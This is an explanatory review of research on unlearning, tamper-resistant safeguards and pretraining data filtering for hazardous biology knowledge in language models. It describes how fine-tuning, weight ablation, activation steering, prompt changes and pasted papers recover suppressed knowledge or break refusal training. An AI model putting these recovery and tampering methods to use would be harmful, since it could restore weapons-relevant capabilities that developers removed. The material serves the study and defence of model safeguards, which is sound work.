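The unlearned language models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion weights. They are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026, and it is an open question whether unlearning works better or worse on those larger models.

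### Evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge

If training on filler text can bring back an answer, the answer was probably still in the weights. The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves most of the stored knowledge in place and adds a relatively small change that keeps it out of the model's output. Further training disrupts that change, and the knowledge reappears.

Łucki and colleagues looked for the change directly and found small sets of weights that accounted for the drop in biology scores (0.9 per cent of the network for RMU and 2.0 per cent for NPO). When they switched these weights off, the RMU model's score rose from 29.9 to 54.0 per cent and the NPO model's from 29.5 to 40.4. Switching weights off can't add knowledge to a model, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge had survived. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and cancelled a pattern in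 the model's internal activity, much as Du and colleagues did with refusals. The RMU model then scored 64.7 per cent, slightly above the original model. The NPO model reached only 45.1 per cent, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning.

Yang and colleagues approached the question by measuring how much each neuron (a single value in the model's internal activity) helps or hinders the right answer:

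A = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the right answer. A positive A means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means it works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the supporting neurons should lose their influence. For most of the methods they tested, opposing neurons gained more influence than supporting neurons lost, and much of the support remained. They call these opposing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

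A model that has really forgotten something should process it like something it never learned. Ren and colleagues review an experiment that tested this with fictitious authors. Before unlearning, the model's internal activity was similar for authors it was due to forget, authors it was to keep and authors it had never encountered. Afterwards, the activity was still similar for the last two groups but different for the forgotten authors, so the model evidently still recognised them. When researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary one, the model did badly on the ordinary one too, as if the name had made it act ignorant in general.

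Hu and colleagues offer a reason why retraining on related text can restore unlearned knowledge. They taught a model long lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they retrained it on extracts that stopped at "Anthony", "Mark" also became more likely, although it appeared nowhere in the new text. The model eventually produced the pair in every test if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23 per cent of tests if three times, and in none if only once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them. Virology has many such links, which is a reason to expect recovery there too.

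Xiao and colleagues try to explain the speed. They broke down the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B into components, from the few that vary most between texts to a long tail that hardly varies. Unlearning mostly changed the large components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Their approximate formula for the share of component k that retraining reverses is:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

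T is the amount of retraining, σ_k² is how much the component varies and c is a constant. By this formula, a component that varies a hundred times as much recovers a hundred times as fast. Unlearning therefore has most of its effect on the components where further training reverses it first. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related weakness in standard NPO, which leaves the weights in a state that small changes can reverse.

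Unlearned answers can sometimes be recovered without fine-tuning. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers recovered some by changing only the prompt. The paper traces the effect of unlearning to a shift in the model's focus away from key words in the question.

In all of these accounts, much of the knowledge survives, but they differ on whether a few weights, opposing neurons, or broad patterns of activity suppress it. Finding the suppressing weights also does not reveal where the knowledge is stored. Ren and colleagues cite work in which unlearning succeeded just as well when researchers changed randomly chosen parts of the network.

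### Recovery compared with learning from scratch

Any model can learn almost anything with enough training, and Łucki and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent relearning altogether. They find it telling that unlearned models relearn at a "disproportionately fast rate". A model that had never learned any virology couldn't get the facts from a small sample of general text, because the sample doesn't contain them.

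*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) measures recovery against a model retrained without the forgotten facts, but it studies knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. The closest comparison for language models comes from Rosati and colleagues, who retrained nine unlearned models and one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered text.

At one training strength, all nine unlearned models passed 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The filtered model was still at 48 per cent after more than seven times as much training as the slowest of them had needed. Under stronger training it passed 60 per cent, but took roughly two to six times as long as the unlearned models, even though it had started at 41 per cent, well above them. The fastest unlearned models needed hardly more training than the original Llama model, which had not undergone unlearning.

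The comparison is imperfect because the filtered model belongs to a different family from the Llama models. Rosati and colleagues note that its unfiltered counterpart also fails to learn in gentle training runs, so some of the filtered model's slowness may be unrelated to its lack of prior knowledge. The original Llama model started at 48 per cent and needed training to reach 60, so the last part of every rise probably includes new learning or practice with the questions. But the unlearned models rose from the twenties to the high forties with very little training, and the return of old knowledge explains that rise much better than nine models each learning the subject anew.

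## Theory and defences meant to slow relearning

Even if unlearning leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in the weights, a developer might make it slow to recover. Several defences aim for weights at which the model works normally but further training to recover that knowledge makes little progress.

### Slow training on uneven and flat ground

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent or a close variant. At each step, the training program works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves them a short way in that direction. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, training is a walk downhill. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move for a given slope.

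The walk is slow when the landscape curves much more sharply in one direction than in another. Imagine a model with only two weights, x and y, and this loss:

L = ½(a·x² + y²)

The loss is lowest where both weights are zero. Both start at 1, and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and y by 1 − η. With a = 2, a learning rate of 0.5 takes x to zero in one step and halves y each time, so y falls below 0.01 in seven steps. With a = 1,000, the same learning rate would multiply x by −499 at every step, and the loss would grow without limit. To prevent this, the learning rate has to stay below 0.002. At 0.001, y shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step and needs 4,603 steps to fall below 0.01. The ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, called the condition number, κ, is 2 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

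A plateau slows gradient descent in a different way, by leaving almost no slope to follow. Each step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate η times the square of the slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step lowers the loss by about 0.1 when the slope is 1, but by only 0.00001 when the slope is 0.01.

A defender wants hazardous text to produce a landscape like one of these while ordinary text keeps a normal one. This is hard because the model uses the same weights for both.

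### Simulated tampering during training

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, gets at the landscape indirectly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from an unlearned model and repeatedly simulate an attack on it. They fine-tune a copy on hazardous material for a short while, check what the copy has recovered, and adjust the original so that the next copy will recover less. The objective is to find the weights θ that minimise:

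λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked model still fails on the hazardous material, L_retain is low if the original model keeps its other abilities, and the two λs set the balance between these losses. When Tamirisa and colleagues defined failure as a high loss for the attacker, training made that loss spike for a few steps and then fall again. They had more success when they rewarded uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spreads its guesses widely.

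Tamirisa and colleagues now claim less resistance to fine-tuning for TAR than they did in an earlier version of their paper. They originally claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests against 28 attacks, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Their 2025 version claims "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues used the released model and the original code to repeat three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45 per cent. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60 per cent, close to its level before unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used much shorter attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable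 More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, and TAR mostly resisted them. The table also includes the retest by Rosati and colleagues. All these models scored between 25 and 29 per cent before the attacks.

| Test of TAR | Length of retraining | WMDP biology score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, later version | 500 steps by default | 35% on average over 26 attacks |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 steps | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
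| Che and colleagues | Up to 16 steps | 36% at most |
| Rosati and colleagues | Up to 510 steps | Past 60% within about 130 steps, except in the gentlest runs (31%) |

These results are compatible if TAR delays recovery without preventing it. In the runs where both models passed 60 per cent, the TAR model needed roughly two to three times as many steps as an RMU model. A 16-step test is too short to show this recovery, and an average over many attacks hides it. An attacker would choose an attack that works, and Qi and colleagues point out that two of the original 28 broke TAR in both groups' tests but had little effect on the reported mean.

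Qi and colleagues also looked for the cause of the delay. The first few steps of retraining produced enormous gradients, which seem to have pushed the weights in the wrong direction, and most of the protection disappeared when training was steadier. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to design their defence to avoid a similar early explosion. The knowledge had probably survived, since training on the retain set alone restored much of the biology score.

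TAR also damages the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report an average loss of 10.6 points on MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed field. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests and found that the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74 to 5 per cent. The model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did.

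### Defences that change internal activity

Circuit breaking (also known as representation rerouting) causes much less damage. It trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text is at right angles to the original model's activity on the same text. As in RMU, a second loss term keeps the activity on other text close to the original.

Latent adversarial training is an addition to methods like these. During training, an opponent program makes small changes δ to the model's internal activity h, looking for the change that best brings back the unwanted behaviour. The model then learns to behave well despite it:

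min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss on the desired behaviour, and ε limits the size of the internal change. Training the model against the worst such change is meant to help it withstand unforeseen attacks too.

Che and colleagues applied these and other methods to the biology material in Llama-3-8B. They then attacked the models with prompts and tampering, which here includes fine-tuning and changes to internal activity. The table gives WMDP biology scores and a general score, out of 10, for written answers.

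| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Prompts had almost no effect on circuit breaking, and the method barely harmed the model's writing, but tampering undid it within 16 steps. Latent adversarial training did not improve RMU here, though only one version was tested, on one model. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" because the model could hardly write fluently. Qi and colleagues measured a smaller drop for the released TAR model on a similar test of written answers, from 6.8 to 5.3, so the damage may vary between versions.

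Tamirisa and colleagues found the same weakness when they used circuit breaking to make a model refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the circuit-breaking model, compared with 73 per cent on the ordinary refusal-trained model and 64 per cent on a TAR model. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training prepare a model for unusual prompts or internal activity while its weights stay fixed, so their results against prompts are weak evidence of how well they work once someone can change the weights.

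### Immunisation and plateaus

Model immunisation works on the landscape directly. Earlier versions tried to give harmful training a high condition number, relying on a classical result about gradient descent:

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

The left side is the squared distance from the best weights, θ*, after t steps. If κ is 1,000, the formula guarantees only that this quantity shrinks by a tenth of a per cent per step. Training can go faster, because the formula gives an upper limit on the remaining distance. If y had started at zero in the two-weight example, a single step would have reached the lowest point despite a condition number of 1,000.

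Nguyen and colleagues took up this gap by deriving a lower limit on the loss that remains after t steps, which is the kind of bound a defender needs. It stays high if the condition number is large and the slopes along the way are small, so they argue that a defence should create a plateau as well. Their method, BECON, imagines a short step of length ρ in the direction an attacker would take. The harmful loss then changes roughly as follows:

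L_H(after the step) ≈ L_H(θ) − ρ‖∇L_H(θ)‖

The last term is the step length times the slope, so penalising the drop in loss reduces the slope. BECON combines this penalty with ordinary refusal training and two terms that raise the highest estimated curvature and lower the lowest.

Most of their tests concern refusals. In one, they simulated a company's fine-tuning service where a fifth of the customer's data was harmful. After ordinary refusal training, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 23.9 per cent of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this only to 20.1 per cent. The plateau alone reduced it to 10.4 per cent, and the two together to 3.7 per cent. This is good evidence for the plateau account, at least when the company controls the training.

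With open weights, the protection did not last. The share of harmful outputs was 1 per cent after five passes through purely harmful data, 27 per cent after 20 and about 53 per cent after 100, almost as high as for TAR. The loss of general ability was modest by comparison: half a point on MMLU and about four points on two reasoning tests.

In their one test on removed knowledge, Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B. After three passes through relearning data, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 26 to 51 per cent with NPO alone but stayed at 26 with BECON. BECON might still have failed in a longer test, since the refusals had also survived a few passes before they failed.

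The bounds also assume that the loss landscape has positive curvature everywhere, which is not true of real language models, and that every training step uses all the data, which is rarely true of fine-tuning. They can help researchers choose defences to try, but they don't guarantee that relearning will be slow in a real attack.

### A limit on slowing training

Rosati and colleagues asked in February 2026 how far any defence of this kind could go. They consider three ways to slow gradient descent. A defender could trap it in a bad low point, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find. The defender could move the weights further from those the attacker wants, but a pre-trained model already lies close to weights that suit many tasks. That leaves curvature, because a sharply curved landscape forces the attacker to take short steps. For the best possible method that uses only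 slopes, on a well-behaved landscape, the standard guarantee requires this many steps:

k ≥ √(2C·d²/ε) − 1

C is the highest curvature, d is the distance to the best weights, and ε is the remaining loss the attacker will accept. A hundredfold increase in curvature therefore means about ten times as many steps.

They then prove that a defender can raise the highest curvature as far as they like by changing the weight matrices, without changing the model's answers. Their method, SpecDef, does this once before release and takes under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. When they retrained an unlearned Llama model protected by a strong enough version of SpecDef, training broke down at every learning rate they tried and the biology score stayed near 20 per cent. With the weakest version, the score averaged 42 per cent after the gentlest runs. General test scores changed by about a point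 at most. However, SpecDef blocks all further training, including a laboratory's legitimate fine-tuning.

Their second result is a limit on how secure such defences can be. Under certain assumptions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without bound, and an informed attacker can undo any such change with resources proportional to the model's size. The defender can't stop this attacker by making the change more extreme, because the resources needed to undo it grow much more slowly than the strength of the defence. In a test on a small model, making SpecDef a hundred times stronger increased the size of the model the attacker had to train from about four times that of the protected model to about ten times.

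The proof assumes that inputs have a limited size and that the network's other components don't greatly amplify small changes, which Rosati and colleagues consider realistic for common designs. It also assumes that the attacker understands the defence and can alter the model's structure. Most importantly, the limit applies to defences that work by slowing training, not to a model that lacks the knowledge.

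### Distillation into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, try to produce such a model from an unlearned one. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student can copy what the teacher shows but not what it hides:

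min over student of D(p_teacher, p_student)

D measures the distance between their answers. In terms of Rosati and colleagues' three options, this puts the model a substantial distance from the weights an attacker wants, which small adjustments to a finished model can't do.

In small tests, which included removing Korean from a model trained on English and Korean, the strongest version of the method resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from the start on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power. Another version needs less computing power because it starts the student from a partly randomised copy of the teacher, but it resists relearning less well. The main drawback is the computing power required, which is large for a leading model. The student may also inherit any hazardous knowledge that still appears in the teacher's outputs. The nine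 unlearned models that Rosati and colleagues retested did not include a distilled one, so their comparison does not show how well the method would work on a subject like virology.

### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders of these methods can reply that security rarely comes with guarantees. Qi and colleagues, who did much to expose TAR's weaknesses, compare the problem to certifying household safes. One common rating means a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find this useful even though no safe is unbreakable. A developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering a model resists and for how long, provided testers had tried hard to break it within those limits.

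The comparison is fair, but current defences would rate poorly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a small model cost about $200. At that rate, the 130 or so steps that TAR withstood would cost a few dollars. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size, so the cost for a much larger model is unknown. These defences also mostly increase the number of training steps an attacker needs. They don't change the need for good data, which may be the tighter limit.

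Rosati and colleagues expect even a substantial training cost to deter only attackers with little skill or money, and not a state that wants weapons. Publication would weaken even that deterrent, because one skilled person can remove the safeguard from an open-weight model and publish the result, and then nobody else has to pay for the training.

The case for slowing relearning is stronger where the attacker doesn't hold the weights. When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, it sets the length of training, and customers can't restructure the model or share an altered copy. BECON did well in a simulation of this setting. Slower relearning could also keep well-meaning users from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards, even if it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

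## Experiments on models never taught the material

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material, whereas data filtering should keep a model from ever learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their matching filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

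### A keyword list and a classifier

The researchers trained a series of models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in scientific papers and instructional text. Only the filtering differed between models, so it should account for any differences in what they know.

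The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for about 6,000 terms, which a language model compiled from scientific papers. Li and colleagues had collected those papers for WMDP as examples of knowledge related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, roughly nine in ten, stay in the training text. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and identifies those that are about the restricted subject. A notice telling people to cover their mouths when they cough might contain some of the terms, but the classifier should let it through.

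O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document that the list flags. It removed 8.42 per cent of the web documents, or about 34 million, and 9.36 per cent of the documents in the final mixture. The weak filter treats the web text in the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents flagged there, so the strong filter probably discards much ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Running the classifier took about 0.83 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model.

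The keyword list came from the same body of papers as the WMDP questions. The filter may therefore be more thorough at removing material covered by WMDP than at removing hazardous biology in general.

### Scores before fine-tuning

The scores below are from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's public page for the models. The multiple-choice column leaves out the guessable questions, and chance is about 25 per cent in every column.

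| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 23.9% | 43.5% |
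| Strong filter, with circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing on the cloze questions and about half of it on multiple choice. The weak filter barely lowered the MMLU score, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The strong filter's slightly higher multiple-choice score is probably due to chance, since the test has only 868 questions.

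O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half of the full WMDP biology set correctly, whereas some open-weight models now score about 86 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a small model from learning a modest amount of virology. It is unknown whether the same filter would work as well on a model that learns more from each document.

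### Scores after fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. All the models improved. The circuit-breaking models, whose defence scrambles internal activity on the topic, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences applied after training.

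Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, says in the University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, because the filtered models' scores rose. In their own summary, O'Brien and colleagues use the term "tamper-resistance" rather than "tamper-robustness", and they don't expect filtering to hold against unlimited good data. In the February 2026 retest by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model eventually caught up with the unlearned ones, which supports this view.

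The results for harmless fine-tuning are clearer. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, just as unlearning did in experiments by Łucki and colleagues. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model for a harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to bring back hazardous knowledge by accident.

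An attacker who wants a model to have knowledge it was never taught has to supply that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, based on the cost of developing WMDP, that collecting good training material could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Material on real weapons might be even harder to collect.

When O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to push them towards right answers, the filtered models improved a surprising amount on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. They suspect that this taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests instead of drawing out knowledge of biology. They also added false statements about biological threats to the training text, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores. False text about viruses may still have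 made the models more familiar with the subject, which could help them rule out bad answers.

Researchers also dispute why the filtered models were slow to learn. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information from a model's weights does not guarantee slow relearning and may not explain the resistance seen in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can lack a fact entirely and still learn it quickly, so the filtered models may really have lacked knowledge of virology but been easier to teach than they first appeared.

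### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Someone with a filtered model may not need to train it. They can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, or connect the model to a search engine to find it.

O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question, and the filtered models, lacking the facts, scored close to chance. In the open-book version, the prompt also included the abstract, and the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, so they could still understand the material when given it.

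The open-book test is easy in some respects, because the model always gets the right passage, with nothing misleading around it, and only has to find the answer. Someone planning an attack would have to know what to look for, and would need help combining many sources and filling in what they leave out. A model with no background in virology might be bad at that. But these models were small and had no training in following instructions or using tools. The leading models of 2026 can carry out long searches and work through what they find, so they would probably make much better use of the same papers.

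This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only when a trusted user is asking. The vaccine laboratory would get answers drawn from the database, which the anonymous user could not access. This would be much cheaper than training a separate model for each tier. But the anonymous user could still paste in public papers, so the company would need to keep its classifiers.

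### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

Circuit breaking has roughly the opposite strengths to filtering. Fine-tuning undoes it, but until then it stops a model from reasoning about the topic, wherever the information comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to filtered models, the models resisted answering the open-book questions even though the answer was in the prompt. The combination also helped against prompts containing 16 worked examples, a test in which filtering alone had done worse than circuit breaking alone. Circuit breaking added little or nothing to filtering's protection against fine-tuning.

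The combination failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, as did every other defence they tested. This is probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking and the abstracts supply the facts that the filter removed. Anyone who has a model's weights can do both. A company that runs the model itself is better placed to prevent this, because it can check what customers train on and what they paste into prompts.

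Combining the strong filter with circuit breaking also lowered the MMLU score to 39.5 per cent, more than five points below the unfiltered model's. The score fell less in versions that included latent adversarial training.

### Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried filtering on a broader subject in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). To remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the researchers used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, discarded those above a threshold, and pre-trained models from scratch on the rest.

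At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, give or take 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33 per cent, because they count only the part of the score above random guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Its score was already low, so the drop of 2.9 points is weak evidence about a model that knows a lot. By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of its model's advantage on multiple-choice questions, although the two studies used different selections of questions. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science questions, prose or code. The mathematics results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

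Chen and colleagues found it hard to judge a filter before training a model on its output. They built six classifiers and tested most of them on documents written by language models. The best, a large model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) given written instructions on what to flag, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training text, so they used it only to check the documents that the small model flagged. The resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's WMDP score instead of lowering it. The researchers suggest that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents.

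They did not fine-tune the filtered models to see whether the knowledge came back, and they list this as future work. Results from other companies are also limited. OpenAI, for example, reduced the biology-related text in gpt-oss's training data, but according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict.

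### Filtering out medicine as a stand-in

Two groups have studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Small models learn some medicine, but too little about weapons for a test to detect.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Removing words and phrases reduced medical knowledge more for the same loss in biology. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

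When fine-tuned on medical papers, the largest document-filtered model needed only about 1.5 times as much text as a model unlearned with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. Removing individual words instead of whole documents raised that ratio to 13. For larger models, undoing any of these measures took a smaller share of the computing power used in pre-training.

A common objection to filtering is that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't understand. Rathi and Radford also tested this, by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words learned this better than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned it badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So the force of the objection depends on how the developer filters.

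Document filtering did worse still in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). The largest filtered model, which had about a billion weights and had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, caught up with the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi got better results by adding gradient ascent during pre-training, which meant training the model in reverse on some of the removed documents at regular intervals. This increased the amount of medical text the largest model needed to catch up by a factor of about 20, compared with three for the smallest model. That is a large improvement, but the new total of about 2 million tokens is still very small.

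These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models still lagged behind unfiltered ones after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Much of the difference probably comes from what the studies measured. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on particular facts. The medical studies measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which can improve quickly as the model picks up the style and vocabulary of such papers. The unfiltered model used for comparison had no extra training on them. A model could therefore catch up on this measure long before it could answer a doctor's questions.

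Glarou and Jaggi's figures also give some idea of how much filtering harms neighbouring subjects. Their largest filtered model did clearly worse than the unfiltered model on medical questions, where its loss was 1.27 higher. Its loss was 0.44 higher on biology questions and almost the same on general questions. A vaccine laboratory using a model filtered for virology should expect a similar pattern.

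### Weaker results for models of biological sequences

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. A genomic model learns to predict what comes next in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Scientists use such models in research and drug development. Some developers leave sequences they consider hazardous out of the training data, for the same reason that others filter text.

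Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to check whether excluding hazardous data from training works. They found that exclusion was less durable than it had appeared. In some cases fine-tuning quickly restored abilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent, and what the model learned carried over to related material it had not trained on. Some of the relevant information seemed to be present in the model before any fine-tuning. They conclude that developers of such models should not rely on filtering alone.

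*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) later reported a similar result for models trained on proteins. Filtering the training data made the models worse at the excluded material without harming their performance on the rest, and the effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning could undo it with little compute.

The difference may arise because facts in text are often arbitrary. A model usually can't supply the release date of *Pac-Man* or the method a particular laboratory used if it has never read it, because such facts can't be worked out from general reading. Biological sequences, however, follow shared rules of chemistry and evolution. A model that has learned those rules from permitted sequences already has much of what it needs to make sense of the excluded ones, and fine-tuning only has to supply the rest. This would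 also explain why Wei and colleagues found some of the information in the model from the start.

O'Brien and colleagues found something similar in language models. They took two small models from another team, one of which had been trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unfiltered model then scored 0.55 for harmful compliance and the filtered model 0.56, so filtering had made almost no difference. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help. Like these tendencies, the ability to predict a biological sequence may draw on patterns found throughout the training data.

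The choice of test could also explain part of the gap. Researchers usually judge sequence models by how well they predict, and filtering also looked fragile in language models when Glarou and Jaggi judged them that way. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of model on precise facts and on general prediction.

If shared rules are the main reason, filtering training data could become less effective as language models improve, because a stronger model can infer more of the missing material from the rest. Rathi and Radford instead found that filtering had more effect on larger models, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights and the subject was medicine.

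## Models with removable knowledge modules

Offering N capability profiles through separately filtered models takes N training runs. In their July 2026 paper, Roland and colleagues trained five such models for comparison, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one restricted field each. Training all five took five times as much computing power as training one ordinary model.

The method is meant to produce the same five versions from a single training run by making the model store each restricted field in a part that the developer can delete. Ordinary training doesn't let the developer control which weights store a fact, so the method has to confine what the model learns from a text to chosen weights.

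### Controlling which weights learn

Training normally adjusts every weight according to its gradient, the slope of the loss for that weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. The simplest version changes each weight w by:

Δw = −η · m · ∂L/∂w

Here m is the mask, and L and η are the loss and learning rate of ordinary gradient descent. Training on the text changes the weight as usual if m is 1 and leaves it unchanged if m is 0. Cloud and colleagues mostly placed their masks further back in the calculation, on the signals that pass between neurons, for the same purpose.

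They tried this on a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, trained the model to store what it learned from stories about forests and trees in those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed more of the model's knowledge of forests than filtering did, because a filter leaves every unlabelled forest story in the training text. When they labelled all the stories, filtering was the most resistant to fine-tuning on 64 forest stories.

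Cloud and colleagues explain the first result by an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons are good at predicting the labelled forest stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves little error to train the rest of the network on forests. In another experiment, they directed only the word "California" to a single value in the model's internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that value included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not directed anywhere.

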